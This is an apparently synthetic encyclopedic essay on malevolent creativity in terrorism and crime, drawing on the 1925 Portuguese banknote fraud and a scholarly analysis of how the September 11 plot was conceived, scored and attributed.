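# Terrorist and criminal innovation as creativity in adversarial settings

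## What creativity means when the goal is to harm or cheat

Malevolent creativity is the production of ideas that are new, effective and deliberately meant to harm others. Psychologists have studied it under that name since 2008, largely with the tools they already used to study inventions and works of art. The term covers acts ranging from terrorism and fraud to workplace sabotage. Scholars of terrorism and crime have taken up the same questions because a new method is harder to anticipate.

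In the well-documented Portuguese banknote fraud of 1925, Artur Alves Reis, a white-collar worker in his twenties, posed as an agent of the Bank of Portugal. He persuaded Waterlow and Sons, a London firm that held the Bank's printing plates, to print genuine-looking notes. In *The Effects of the 1925 Portuguese Bank Note Crisis*, Wigan (2004) estimates that he spent about £1 million of them, or 0.88% of Portugal's GDP. Reis was buying up shares in the Bank of Portugal when a Lisbon newspaper exposed him that December. A British law lord later said that it would be difficult to find a parallel for the crime's "ingenuity and audacity".

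### New, and effective by the attacker's own standard

Most psychologists call a thing creative if it is both new and valuable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), this definition is so widely accepted that it is called "the standard definition", though some write "useful" or "effective" instead of "valuable". A meaningless string of letters may be new, but it isn't creative because it has no value. It is what Kant called "original nonsense". *The Value of Malevolent Creativity* (Pearson, 2020) gives the example of a mass-produced kitchen knife, which is useful but isn't creative because it isn't new.

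Plenty of crime is effective without being new. In *Creativity and Crime*, Cropley and Cropley describe a teenager in a small Canadian city who wanted to see a film but had no money. He stole a new television from a parked truck and sold it in a bar for $20, because that would cover a ticket and popcorn. He saw the film, and police arrested him that evening. The theft met his immediate need, but nothing about it was new. Cropley and Cropley reserve the term "creative crime" for cases such as a con artist devising a new way to defraud an organisation.

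Value is the harder half of the definition to apply to harmful acts. Reis's notes added to Portugal's inflation, and Wigan argues that the scandal destroyed confidence in the republic, which the army overthrew the following May. Researchers on malevolent creativity avoid this problem by measuring effectiveness against the attacker's own goal. On this view, which they call functional creativity, a new product is creative if it does what its maker wanted, even if it harms others. Some philosophers don't call such acts creative. David Novitz preferred "ingenious destructiveness", which keeps "creative" as a term of praise. According to Pearson, Berys Gaut replied that many people sense something creative in certain evil acts, and that Novitz's relabelling doesn't explain that intuition.

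Gaut also found a fault in the functional definition. If an attack must meet its maker's need to be creative, then a plot stops being creative when police foil it the night before, even though the plan hasn't changed. He suggests asking whether a thing is good of its kind, since a foiled plan can still be a good plan. Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity without Value*, think even this standard is too strict. They imagine an elaborate torture device that kills its victims too quickly to torture them. It is useless to its maker and bad of its kind, but they would still call it creative, so they drop value from the definition and require only novelty and the right sort of imaginative process. Pearson objects that this reverses the order of explanation, because people are called creative on the basis of what they make, and it does not follow that everything they make afterwards is creative.

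Pearson proposes that the value lies in a pleasurable kind of surprise, similar to wonder or curiosity, that very original things produce in people who see them. He cites research in which curiosity was one of the main emotions that drew Americans to news coverage of the September 11 attacks. He may well be right about how people use the word "creativity", but his proposal is less useful for preventing attacks, because an observer's surprise doesn't show whether a plan would have worked. The functional definition, with Gaut's correction, seems better for that purpose because it lets people judge a plan by whether it could have served its maker's goal, and judge the execution separately.

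### Having the idea and carrying it out

Researchers distinguish creativity, which is having an idea, from innovation, which is putting it into practice. In *Generating, evaluating, endorsing, and implementing malevolent creativity*, Perchtold-Stefan, Rietzschel and Baas (2025) add steps in between, in which a person judges a harmful idea worthwhile and chooses it over the alternatives. Only the last step, implementation, harms anyone, and psychologists know least about it because nearly all their studies measure ideas.

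In the usual test, participants are given a provocation and write down as many original ideas for revenge as they can in a set time. In one item, a neighbour promises money for help renovating a flat, then insists when the work is done that the helper imagined the whole thing. The researchers count the ideas that are both harmful and at least moderately original. Other researchers ask people how often they think of new ways to punish someone, or how often they play tricks out of revenge. Test scores and self-reports correlate only weakly, at between 0.14 and 0.36, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A high test score is weak evidence that a person would carry out any of the ideas. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues give several reasons for caution, including that participants may be inventive about revenge merely because the experimenter asked them to be.

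In terrorism research, "innovation" means a group's adoption of a method, weapon or type of target that is new to it or new to the world. A group can therefore innovate by copying, without anyone in it having an original idea.

### Person, process, product and press

Creativity researchers divide their subject into four aspects: the product, the process that produced it, the person, and the "press", meaning the pressures and opportunities in the surroundings. Cropley and Cropley start with the product and work backward. Reis's product was a banknote that the Bank of Portugal's board could hardly tell from a real one. Analysts use separate criteria to score such products, and attacks in particular.

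The process is how someone arrives at the idea. J. P. Guilford, whose presidential address to the American Psychological Association in 1949 opened the modern study of creativity, distinguished convergent thinking, which seeks the single best answer, from divergent thinking, which produces many. Later models add phases such as preparation, illumination and implementation. Reis described his own process in an account written in prison, which Wigan calls "self-congratulatory". He dated the idea to an earlier jail term in 1924. Germany's inflation had made him curious about how Portugal issued its money, and he learned from a former prime minister's speech that the Bank sometimes had notes printed in secret without entering them in its books. He then began to wonder who would notice another unrecorded issue.

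The most consistent finding about individuals is that people who are more creative in general are also better at thinking of ways to do harm. People with traits such as psychopathy and sadism score higher when they report on their own malevolent ideas, but the link shrinks or disappears when other people rate how original the ideas are. This is probably largely because the self-report questions mostly measure malice and only partly originality. These traits seem to relate more to whether someone is willing to do harm than to how inventive the harm would be.

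A person's surroundings affect harmful creativity, at least in the laboratory. Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants played a bargaining game, and those whose partner could impose large losses on them produced more malevolent tactics in a later negotiation. In another experiment, participants who were made to feel socially excluded devised more creative revenge against people who had not excluded them. These experiments involved small provocations and imaginary reprisals, so their results can't be extended to a bombing campaign, but they do count against the idea that only a rare type of person invents ways to do harm.

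Conditions in Portugal were unusually favorable to Reis, and his idea would have got much less far in a country with sound money. Portuguese notes had not been convertible into gold or silver since 1891. The Bank could legally issue notes worth up to twice its share capital, but by 1924 its note issue had passed a hundred times that capital. It also had no department to look for duplicate serial numbers.

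### New to whom, and new in what way

The philosopher Margaret Boden separates personal novelty, which is newness to the person who had the idea, from historical novelty, which is newness in all of history. Anything historically new is also personally new, but an idea can be personally new even if someone else had it first. Newton worked out the calculus without knowing that Leibniz was doing so too, and it would be odd to call Newton uncreative if Leibniz turned out to have finished first. The distinction matters to someone defending a bank or an airport because a method that is only personally new has a record somewhere, and a defender who knows that record may already have a countermeasure.

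Boden also sorts creativity by the kind of thinking that produces the surprise. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as in a horse with wings or Niels Bohr's comparison of the atom to the solar system. She explains the other two types in terms of a conceptual space, which is a set of basic elements and the rules for combining them, such as the rules of chess or English grammar. Exploratory creativity finds something in the space that the rules always allowed. For example, Dickens could call Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner" because grammar had never limited the number of adjectives before a noun. Transformational creativity changes a rule, which makes something possible that was not possible before. Schoenberg arrived at atonal music by dropping the requirement that a piece begin and end in the same key.

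The banknote fraud is hard to classify. It looks combinational because its parts were old. People had forged contracts and impersonated officials for centuries, and Reis himself had entered the Angolan civil service in 1916 using a degree from an Oxford engineering school that never existed. But one could also say that counterfeiting had a rule, that the counterfeiter makes the false note, and that Reis dropped it by getting the real printer to do the work. The classification depends on how one draws the conceptual space of counterfeiting, which nobody had done before Reis. Most attempts to say that a harmful plan is "only" a recombination of known elements have the same problem.

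### When someone wants the idea to fail

Definitions of creativity developed for things like bridges and symphonies leave out the opponent. When Brunel designed the Clifton Suspension Bridge, he didn't have to plan for a rival engineer trying to bring it down. An attacker or a fraudster faces people whose job is to defeat whatever he devises. Creativity researchers call the attacker's and defender's products competing solutions, each designed to defeat the other. How well either one works therefore depends on the other side's latest move, and can change overnight even if the product itself stays the same.

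Defenders can be creative too. Cropley and Cropley give the example of police in Boston, who could not get witnesses to talk because people feared reprisals if anyone saw them with an officer. The police set up a number people could text, then rebuilt an ice-cream truck as a half-disguised patrol car and sent it round the worst neighbourhood on hot days. Uniformed officers handed out free ice cream and reminded the children of the number, and usable tips rose sharply.

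Secrecy also handicaps the attacker. An inventor in an ordinary firm shows a draft to colleagues, hears what is wrong with it and looks for allies to help build it. Reis could do little of this. He told the printers that the Bank of Portugal's directors were bitterly divided over the deal, so all contact had to go through him, and even his accomplices never knew the whole plan. That kept the secret, but it also meant that nobody could point out the flaws. The nearest thing to a trial came by accident, when a suspicious bank manager sent one of the notes to the Bank for checking and the Bank replied that it was perfectly good.

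Finally, success exposes the method. Reis founded a bank to dispose of the notes, and journalists noticed that it made enormous loans without seeming to need deposits. Their articles brought in a counterfeiting expert, who found the duplicate numbers. Within days the Bank of Portugal had decided to withdraw every 500-escudo note in the country. A method of this kind loses its novelty and its effect once its targets have seen it, whereas a good bridge design becomes more useful as more engineers learn of it.

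### How the field grew

For decades after Guilford's address, researchers mostly treated creativity as a good thing. A few dissented, such as Nebel in 1988 and McLaren in 1993, who discussed its "dark side". In 1999, James, Clark and Cropanzano described a creativity that aims to harm, hinder or harass others or to gain an unfair advantage over them. *Malevolent Creativity: A Functional Model of Creativity in Terrorism and Crime*, published by Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley in 2008, turned these remarks into a research programme and took the September 11 attacks as a leading example. The two Cropleys later extended the analysis to crime in general in *Creativity and Crime*.

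By July 2025 the publications database Scopus listed 182 papers on "dark creativity", according to Perchtold-Stefan and colleagues. That small total includes work on both malevolent creativity and negative creativity, in which the harm is careless or unintended, as when someone finds an ingenious way to skip work and leaves colleagues to pick it up. Fraud can be hard to place in either category, because a swindler may be indifferent to his victims without wishing them ill. Reis, for example, maintained that he had only wanted the capital to build "a great and prosperous Angola". The 2008 paper was about terrorists and criminals, but many later studies have recruited ordinary people and asked them about lying, bullying and getting even.

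## How an attack is judged as a creative product

In their 2008 paper, Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley treated an attack as a product and asked how well it did what its makers intended. They used four criteria that two of them had developed in 2005: relevance and effectiveness (counted as one), novelty, elegance and generalizability. Other researchers have since rated thousands of real attacks on similar scales.

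### Four criteria and their order

The first two criteria require a product to do what its maker wanted and to be new. Elegance is harder to define, but an elegant product is well worked out, with parts that fit together and little waste, so observers tend to see at once why it works. A generalizable product is useful beyond the problem it first solved, either because people can apply it to new situations or because it gives them a new way of looking at a class of problems.

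Effectiveness comes first. Pearson quotes the 2008 paper's statement that a product without it is "merely aesthetic", however new it may be. Cropley and Cropley arrange functional products in a hierarchy. A product that is only effective is routine, like the teenager's theft of the television. Novelty makes an effective product original, elegance raises it another level, and a product that also generalizes is "innovative", a word terrorism researchers use more loosely. Because every level requires effectiveness, a judge can't simply add up the scores, and a plan with top marks for novelty but none for effectiveness doesn't qualify at all.

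Reis's banknotes would rank fairly high in this hierarchy. They passed as real, the way he obtained them was apparently new, and using the Bank's own printer spared him the counterfeiter's usual task of imitating genuine notes. They would score worst on generalizability, because the scheme depended on a central bank that did not check for duplicate serial numbers.

Cropley, Kaufman and Cropley sum up their argument in eleven principles. The most basic is that harmful creativity works the same way as beneficial creativity and differs only in its purpose, which they use to justify borrowing criteria from engineering. They also hold that analysts can study it through its products without access to the people who made them, which is useful with terrorists, who are often dead or in hiding. Other principles cover the competition between attackers' and defenders' solutions and the decay of novelty.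 According to *Malevolent Innovation* (2012), a chapter in the collection *The Dark Side of Creativity*, every creative product "sows the seeds of its own destruction". If these principles hold, a defender can lower an attack's score without changing anyone's motives, either by blocking its effect or by making it unsurprising.

### Scoring September 11

On 11 September 2001, nineteen Al-Qaeda hijackers seized four airliners. Two hit the World Trade Center and one hit the Pentagon. On the fourth, United 93, passengers fought back and the plane crashed in a Pennsylvania field. United 93 is a convenient foiled case to compare with the other three because the plan was the same.

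If Al-Qaeda's aim was to kill large numbers of people and frighten many more, the first three planes on September 11 score as high on effectiveness as any terrorist attack in history. Nearly 3,000 people died that day. If the aim was political, judges could disagree. Osama bin Laden wanted American forces out of Saudi Arabia, and most of them left in 2003. But the United States also invaded Afghanistan within a month, then drove Al-Qaeda out of its bases there. When an attacker has several goals, judges who measure the attack against his own goals still have to choose which one to use.

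United 93 scores much lower. Its hijackers probably meant to hit the White House or the Capitol but reached neither. A judge might still give the attack some points because everyone aboard died and the crash added to the day's horror.

The novelty of the September 11 attacks is more debatable. Hijackings and suicide attacks were both old by 2001, and the plan had grown out of earlier plots against airliners. Judges would give it a middling score if they looked at its parts and a high one if they looked at the combination. According to *Malevolent Innovation*, the novelty that had worked so well in New York and Washington had already decayed by the time the passengers on United 93 acted. On this account, the plan's novelty score changed during the morning, depending on how much its targets knew.

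Few people want to call the attacks elegant, because the word is a compliment. If elegance means simplicity, the attacks were elegant in one respect, since the attackers used their enemy's own aircraft and did not have to build a weapon. But the operation also needed four teams to act on one morning after years of preparation, and a strict judge could mark it down for that. United 93 should get the same score for elegance, unless the judge thinks a well-worked-out plan would have anticipated that passengers could make phone calls.

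The September 11 attacks generalized poorly as a method. They depended on passengers and crews who expected hijackers to want hostages, and that expectation was gone before the last plane crashed. A judge could still give the attacks a high score for showing other groups that civilian transport could do the damage of a large weapon, but that score would be for the idea behind the method, which still applied after the method stopped working.

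### Rating attacks by the thousand

Comparing thousands of attacks requires a written rule for each of these choices. Early research on terrorist innovation relied on case studies. Experts presented seven of them at a workshop on the subject sponsored by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency in August 2010. The handbook chapter *Violent Innovation* (2017) still called for research to measure creativity in terrorism.

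A group centred on the University of Nebraska Omaha has done much of this work. Ligon, Derrick and Harms, in *Destruction Through Collaboration*, argue that researchers must evaluate violent groups by the same criteria as other creative teams. *Introducing the Leadership for the Extreme and Dangerous for Innovative Results (LEADIR)* describes the group's dataset, which covers 280 terrorist groups and 295 leaders active between 2008 and 2017. The group compiled it using a historiometric method, which turns historical records of people and organisations into numbers.

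In *Malevolent Innovation* (a different work from the 2012 chapter), Ligon and Logan (2019) analysed 7,116 attacks from the Global Terrorism Database, an open-source record of attacks around the world. Their study appeared in *On the Horizon*, a collection for US defence planners by Ackerman, Burnett and colleagues (2019). They rated the attacks on eleven five-point scales. Some concern the method: how unusual the weapon and the type of attack were, how far anyone expected the attack, and how much coordination and expertise it took. Others cover the attack's scope, the target's symbolism, the importance of the processes attacked, and how far the attack fitted the group's ideology and furthered its goal. The remaining scale measures how well the attackers carried out the attack.

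Each scale had a written definition with benchmark examples, and members of US Special Operations Forces reviewed the definitions for clarity and relevance. The review didn't test whether two people would give the same attack the same score, and Ligon and Logan report no figure for agreement between raters. This is a serious gap, because judges could easily differ over September 11 alone.

They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of ratings that rise and fall together. They expected up to four groups, corresponding to novelty, relevance, elegance and generalizability, but only novelty and relevance emerged. They credit the list of four to a 1999 paper by Besemer and O'Quin, although that paper's title describes a three-factor model.

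Novelty was mostly related to how the attackers carried out the attack. In Ackerman and colleagues' collection, novel attacks were more likely to come in linked sequences and to involve explosives, and less likely to involve firearms. Relevance had no strong relationship with the weapon, the target or the type of attack. Novel attacks and relevant attacks both caused more deaths and injuries. Attacks high on both dimensions tended to be coordinated and to hit infrastructure, and most were bombings or hijackings.

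The scales probably produce some of these findings. Coordination was one of the eleven ratings, which raised the scores of coordinated attacks. Raters also gave points for the importance of the processes attacked, which favored attacks on infrastructure. The link with casualties is more informative, but raters who scored an attack's execution presumably knew how many people had died.

Other analyses by the same group produced slightly different results. *Cultural Potency and Unique Proficiency*, a 2017 conference paper, covers 3,569 attacks and reports that the two factors in its title explained most of the variation in the ratings. Judging by the names, unique proficiency combines novelty with skill, while cultural potency reflects what an attack means to the people who see it. If so, they closely resemble novelty and relevance. Logan, Ligon and Derrick (2019), in *Measuring Tactical Innovation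 in Terrorist Attacks*, found the dimensions of novelty, relevance and elegance. None of the three analyses found a generalizability dimension, perhaps because a rater looking at a single attack can't see whether the method would work elsewhere.

Novelty can also be measured without raters' opinions. *Predicting Novel Terrorism* (Lampe, Herschinger and colleagues, 2024) follows the economist Joseph Schumpeter in treating novelty as a new combination of resources, most of which already exist. It counts an attack as novel if it was the first in more than three decades to combine a particular weapon, type of attack, type of target and country. For the attack on the World Trade Center, the database lists the weapon as a vehicle, the attack as a hijacking, and the targets as private citizens and businesses. This combination of existing elements was new in the United States.

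This rule gives the same answer whoever applies it, but it can't distinguish attacks more finely than the database's categories do. The first bombing of a type of target in a country is novel even if the bomb is crude, and later ones aren't, even if the bomb is new and ingenious. Even so, Lampe and colleagues also found that novel attacks claimed more victims, which supports Ligon and Logan's result without relying on raters' impressions of originality.

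### When police foil the plot

United 93 illustrates Gaut's objection to the functional definition. If an attack has to succeed to be creative, the hijackers' plan was creative on the three planes that hit their targets but not on United 93, which did not reach its target.

The philosopher Paisley Livingston, who also defends a functional account, doesn't think failures count against it. He argues that people call some failures creative because they make progress towards their makers' goal, as many did in the early years of aviation. Pearson replies that Livingston overlooks the foiled terrorist plot, which may achieve nothing its makers wanted and still seem creative. This seems right when police arrest a cell the night before its attack. An aviation pioneer could learn from a crash and build another aeroplane, but the imprisoned plotters can't try again. Livingston could answer that a later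 group might learn from their trial. But then the plot's creativity would depend on whether anyone happened to read about it.

Gaut's alternative was to ask whether a thing is good of its kind. By this standard, a creative terrorist attack has to be effective at causing terror, even if the terrorists gain nothing by it, while a creative plan only has to be a good plan. All four teams on September 11 therefore had an equally creative plan, although one failed to complete it.

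Hills and Bird object that any product belongs to many kinds and is a better example of some than of others. September 11 was highly effective as a terrorist attack but a poor hijacking, if the point of a hijacking is to win concessions by holding hostages. They accept that the kind the maker intended is usually the most relevant, but they deny that using it solves the problem, because their failed torture device seems creative anyway. They make a similar point about Nikola Tesla, whose ideas included a worthless "thought camera" and a death ray.

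The problem of kinds is less serious for an analyst than for a philosopher, because the analyst wants to know what a plan would have done to its targets, and that settles which kind matters. Deciding what counts as a flaw in the plan is harder. An attack plan has to account for the police, whereas a bridge design does not normally have to account for sabotage. If a plot fails because its members talked carelessly, the plan was worse to that extent, and the functional model correctly rates it lower. If police find the plot by chance during an unrelated arrest, the discovery does not make the plan any worse. United 93 falls between these cases. It took off late, which gave the passengers time to learn about the other planes by phone. The delay was bad luck for the hijackers, but relying on four flights to leave on time was a weakness in the plan.

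Researchers who code attacks can avoid part of this difficulty by scoring novelty and relevance separately, so that a failure can lower an attack's relevance score without changing its novelty score. In *Constraints to malevolent innovation in terrorist attacks*, a study of how limits on a group affect its methods, Logan, Damadzic and colleagues conclude that failures reduce an attack's relevance.

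### Plans that leave no record

The Global Terrorism Database includes failed attacks, but only if the attackers had at least set out to commit them. It omits plots that end in arrests during preparation and plots that the attackers abandon. Police may keep what they know about a plot secret, and an abandoned plan may be known only to the people who dropped it.

The gap is probably wider for novel plans than for familiar ones. An untried method is more likely to go wrong in preparation, and a group has more reasons to drop it. If so, the database is missing many novel plans that failed, and the link between novelty and casualties overstates how dangerous novelty is. The error could also be in the opposite direction, because police recognize preparations for familiar kinds of attack and may catch more of them.

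Many recorded attacks also have no known perpetrator. Lampe and colleagues took 93,110 attacks from 2005 to 2016 from the database, and only 42,252 (45%) could be linked to a perpetrator. For the rest, nobody can say whether the method was new to the group that used it. Even among the 1,121 organisations they could identify, 464 had carried out a single attack, while the most active had carried out 6,490. These gaps matter because Ligon and Logan propose considering a group's past innovation when allocating security resources. A group could look unimaginative because police broke up its most inventive plot early.

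Hindsight can bias ratings even for attacks with a full record. Raters who know an attack killed thousands may find it more original than a failed attack that used the same method. They may also find it more predictable, since people who know how something turned out tend to think they would have seen it coming. Researchers could reduce both errors by removing the outcome from the descriptions they give raters, and they could add foiled plots from court records. Removing the outcome wouldn't work for September 11, because any rater would recognise the plan.

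## How the September 11 plan was put together

The September 11 plan took about seven years to reach its final form, and most of the evidence about its origin comes from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who proposed it. Mohammed grew up in Kuwait and earned an engineering degree in North Carolina in 1986. After his capture in 2003, he told interrogators how he arrived at the idea, how he took it to bin Laden and what bin Laden did with it.

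The official American inquiry relied heavily on those interrogations. The commissioners admit in *Al Qaeda Aims at the American Homeland*, the fifth chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, that it was "challenging" to judge the truth of what captured Al-Qaeda members said. They never met the prisoners and were not allowed to speak to the interrogators. They could submit questions but had no control over whether or how anyone asked them. They tried to check the prisoners' statements against documents and other witnesses. According to American RadioWorks' *New Details of the al Qaeda Plot*, the Commission's staff could corroborate only some of what Mohammed said.

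### From Bojinka to the first proposal

Mohammed's nephew Ramzi Yousef organised the first bombing of the World Trade Center in 1993. Mohammed played a small part, wiring $660 to one of Yousef's accomplices, but Yousef's sudden fame made Mohammed want to plan attacks on the United States himself. In 1994 the two men shared an apartment in Manila and planned to bomb twelve American jumbo jets over the Pacific within two days, a scheme now usually called Bojinka. Yousef set off test bombs in a cinema and on a Philippine Airlines flight, killing a Japanese passenger. The plot collapsed when the Philippine authorities discovered his bomb-making operation, and in February 1995 Pakistani authorities arrested him in Islamabad. By then Mohammed was back at his government job in Qatar.

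Mohammed later claimed that the 1993 attack taught him that explosives were troublesome and that he needed a more novel method. He said that he and Yousef began to think of aircraft as weapons while working on Bojinka, and that by 1995 they had talked about striking the World Trade Center. He also insisted that he had always intended to use large hijacked airliners. This claim is hard to reconcile with a year spent preparing to blow up airliners, unless he meant only the later plan.

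Before Al-Qaeda left Sudan in 1996, its chief of operations, Mohammed Atef, reportedly studied whether hijackings would suit its needs. He decided they would not, because hijackers used them to bargain for prisoners, while Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties and had no friendly country where a plane could land during negotiations. Blowing up planes in flight seemed more promising to him. The commissioners qualify their discussion of this study with the phrase "if it actually existed". If it did, Al-Qaeda's leaders had worked out why hijackings didn't suit their purposes but had not thought of the solution that Khalid Sheikh Mohammed was about to bring them.

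Atef arranged for Mohammed to meet bin Laden at Tora Bora, in Afghanistan, in mid-1996. Mohammed described Bojinka and several other schemes, then proposed training pilots to crash planes into buildings in the United States. Bin Laden listened without saying much and invited him to join Al-Qaeda. Mohammed declined because he wanted to stay free to work with other groups. He told his interrogators that bin Laden had probably agreed to see him only because of Yousef's reputation.

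### What the leaders cut and what they added

Mohammed's original plan, as he described it, was much larger than the attack that took place. Hijackers would seize ten aircraft and crash nine of them into targets on both coasts. Mohammed would be aboard the tenth, where he would kill the adult male passengers, alert the media, land at an American airport and give a speech against US foreign policy. The commissioners called this "theater", with Mohammed as its "self-cast star". Al-Qaeda's leaders were lukewarm and doubted that anything so large and complicated could work.

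Bin Laden approved the idea in late 1998 or early 1999, after Al-Qaeda had bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Mohammed said the bombings convinced him that bin Laden was serious about attacking the United States. Mohammed thought Atef had probably argued for the plan, but nobody could ask Atef, because an American air strike had killed him in November 2001. The surviving account therefore probably gives Mohammed too much of the credit.

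In the spring of 1999, bin Laden, Atef and Mohammed met several times near Kandahar to revise the plan. They dropped the tenth plane and its speech, kept the basic idea and drew up a list of targets. According to Mohammed, bin Laden wanted to hit the White House and the Pentagon, Mohammed wanted to hit the World Trade Center, and all three men wanted to hit the Capitol.

The plan then grew again because two of the four men bin Laden had chosen were Yemenis, who found it much harder than Saudis to get American visas. Mohammed therefore split the operation in two. The Saudis would take part in the attack in the United States, while the Yemenis would help destroy American airliners over East Asia at about the same time. The second half was a revised version of Bojinka, and another prisoner, Tawfiq bin Attash, confirmed that it had been part of the plan. Bin Laden cancelled it in the spring of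 2000, apparently because he thought the two halves would be too hard to coordinate.

Chance also played a large part in the choice of pilots. Late in 1999 four former Hamburg students arrived in Afghanistan, hoping to train there and then fight the Russians in Chechnya. One of them, Ramzi Binalshibh, said they had come because of a conversation with a stranger on a German train. They spoke English and, unlike Al-Qaeda's veteran fighters, were used to living in the West. Bin Laden and Atef recruited them almost at once and put one of them, Mohamed Atta, in charge of the hijackers. Three of the four became pilots in the attack, while Binalshibh, who couldn't get a visa, helped from abroad. The two Saudis originally chosen as pilots never learned to fly.

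The Los Angeles Times' *Al Qaeda Had 10-Plane Plot for U.S., Report Says* describes the attack as a scaled-down version of Mohammed's plan, and adds that the plotters quarrelled over targets, timing and personnel. The leaders contributed to the design mainly by removing parts of it. Such cuts are an easily overlooked form of creativity, and they mattered here because a plan that depended on Mohammed landing a tenth plane and giving a speech would have had many more ways to fail.

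### Old parts in a new arrangement

Nearly every part of the final plan had a precedent. *Rethinking Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11* (Hoffman, 2002) lists earlier attacks in which terrorists seized several airliners at once. The Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked four in 1970, and a group of Salvadoran and Puerto Rican militants took three Venezuelan jets in 1981. Suicide attacks by vehicle were familiar too. Truck bombers killed 241 people at the US Marine barracks in Beirut in 1983, and Al-Qaeda used the same method against the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998.

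Even the idea of crashing a hijacked airliner into a city predated September 11. Hijackers who seized a plane at Karachi in 1986 reportedly meant to crash it into the centre of Tel Aviv. In 1994 members of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group hijacked an Air France plane in Algiers and planned to crash it into Paris. Hoffman argues that these two cases should have shaped American thinking more than the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway did. American planners had concentrated on truck bombs at one extreme and on chemical, biological and computer attacks at the other, and had neglected the hijackings in between.

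The combination mattered because each part made up for a weakness in another. Hijackers who intended to die did not need a friendly country to land in, which was the difficulty Atef had reportedly found. An airliner full of fuel replaced the explosives that Mohammed considered troublesome. Because the hijackers had their own pilots, they did not have to force a captured crew to fly into a building. They also attacked with several planes at once, which, according to Hoffman, the United States had perhaps come to believe was beyond most terrorists.

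In a later paper, *Al Qaeda, Trends in Terrorism, and Future Potentialities*, Hoffman (2003) names three things that were critical to the attack's success: finding a gap in American aviation security, deceiving the people on board, and using suicide to ensure the result. The deception worked because hijacking was familiar, and the people on board expected hijackers to want hostages.

Hoffman listed these three things to argue that none of them depended on having a base in Afghanistan. This seems right about the idea but less convincing about the attack itself, because Bin Laden and Atef met, judged and instructed the Hamburg recruits in Afghanistan.

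### Whose innovation was it?

Until about 2013, most writers on terrorist innovation credited it to leaders. They pointed to Shoko Asahara, who pushed the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo to develop nerve gas, and to Wadie Haddad, who persuaded the PFLP to take up hijacking. In a 2013 study of September 11 in *Security Studies*, which he summarises in *Drivers of Terrorist Innovation*, Moghadam found that innovation had come from both above and below. Bin Laden approved and paid for the operation, chose people for it, scaled it down to something feasible and kept it going despite objections from Al-Qaeda members and the Taliban. Mohammed and Yousef had spent years developing plans against airliners. Moghadam calls Mohammed an independent "terrorist entrepreneur" because he did not belong to Al-Qaeda when he first proposed the attack.

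Moghadam also describes two "integrative" drivers, which needed both leaders and subordinates. First, Al-Qaeda's leaders had a policy of hearing proposals, which helped only if somebody brought them a good one. Second, they decided on operations centrally and left the execution to field commanders. The same is arguably true of almost any organisation that innovates, since a leader has to approve somebody's idea and somebody else has to carry it out. The finding is more useful as a correction to earlier accounts, whose description of terrorist groups did not fit Al-Qaeda well. Those accounts assumed that such groups were centralised, hierarchical and local, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, where Moghadam was a fellow.

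Neumann, Evans and Pantucci (2011) had already argued in *Locating Al Qaeda's Center of Gravity* that Al-Qaeda's strength lay in middle managers who connected its leaders with the grass roots. They were responding to a debate between Hoffman, who emphasised direction by the leaders, and Marc Sageman, who saw a largely leaderless movement. Mohammed was arguably one of these middle managers by 1999, but in 1996 he was an outsider with a proposal, and an analyst who watched only Al-Qaeda's members would have missed him.

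It is harder to establish how much of the idea was Mohammed's. Two other prisoners who had worked with him rated his originality lower than he did. Abu Zubaydah put more weight on his ability to use improvements that others suggested. Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri, who organised the bombing of the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, said that Mohammed had many general ideas for attacks but seldom came up with a specific operation himself. The commissioners suspected some jealousy, but both descriptions fit the history of the planes plot fairly well, because Mohammed supplied the central idea and it became workable only after other people had changed it.

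### Bin Laden as a venture capitalist

In his 2002 article, Hoffman made an influential comparison between bin Laden and a businessman. He wrote that bin Laden ran some operations like the chief executive of a large company, setting goals and issuing orders. In others he acted as a "venture capitalist", inviting ideas from below and funding those he thought promising. Hoffman placed September 11, the Cole bombing and the embassy bombings in the first group. His examples of the second were smaller, such as a plan by Jordanian militants to attack tourists at a hotel in Amman. SBS's *How al-Qaida gets its ideas* recounts that Moghadam later applied the venture capitalist comparison to September 11 as well.

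The comparison fits the years before bin Laden approved the plan better than Hoffman could have known in 2002, when Mohammed was still at large. Mohammed was an outsider, and his proposal was one of many that bin Laden was hearing. The Cole bombing began in a similar way. Nashiri said that he had the idea after noticing American ships off the coast of Yemen, and that he proposed an attack in late 1998. Bin Laden approved it and later provided money. So two of the three operations that Hoffman attributed to bin Laden as chief executive seem to have started as other people's proposals. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, also cites reports by the Commission's staff that trainees in the Afghan camps were encouraged to "think creatively" about mass murder.

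Once he had approved a plan, bin Laden was more closely involved than an investor usually is. An investor may replace a company's managers but doesn't usually choose the staff and decide where they will work. Bin Laden picked the first four operatives, helped to choose the targets and appointed Atta. When Nashiri couldn't find a suitable ship on Yemen's western coast, bin Laden told him to look in Aden. A June 2004 press report carried by the security site OODA Loop says that bin Laden overruled Mohammed, who wanted to drop a hijacker for neglecting his training. It also says that bin Laden refused to extend the plot to the West Coast and Asia, and went ahead despite other leaders' last-minute objections. That report draws on the 9/11 Commission's *Outline of the 9/11 Plot*, which the staff presented as preliminary findings, but the Commission's final account also describes bin Laden and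 Atef as firmly in charge.

Some of the evidence for the venture capitalist comparison also comes from Mohammed, who had a reason to favour it. He described himself as an entrepreneur looking for money and people, and said he would have worked with any organisation able to provide them. The commissioners were sceptical. They wrote that trained operatives who were willing to die were much harder to find than money, and Mohammed never named another group that could have supplied them. Bin Laden also had his own reasons for wanting to attack the United States, whereas an investor can be indifferent to the product as long as it pays. The comparison therefore describes quite well how the idea reached Al-Qaeda, but it describes poorly how the attack was run.

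### Was the attack original?

The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* argues that the September 11 attack "was not original", because the PFLP and others had hijacked planes long before. On this view, the attack was a peak of operational complexity, and few have imitated it because few groups could manage the planning and coordination.

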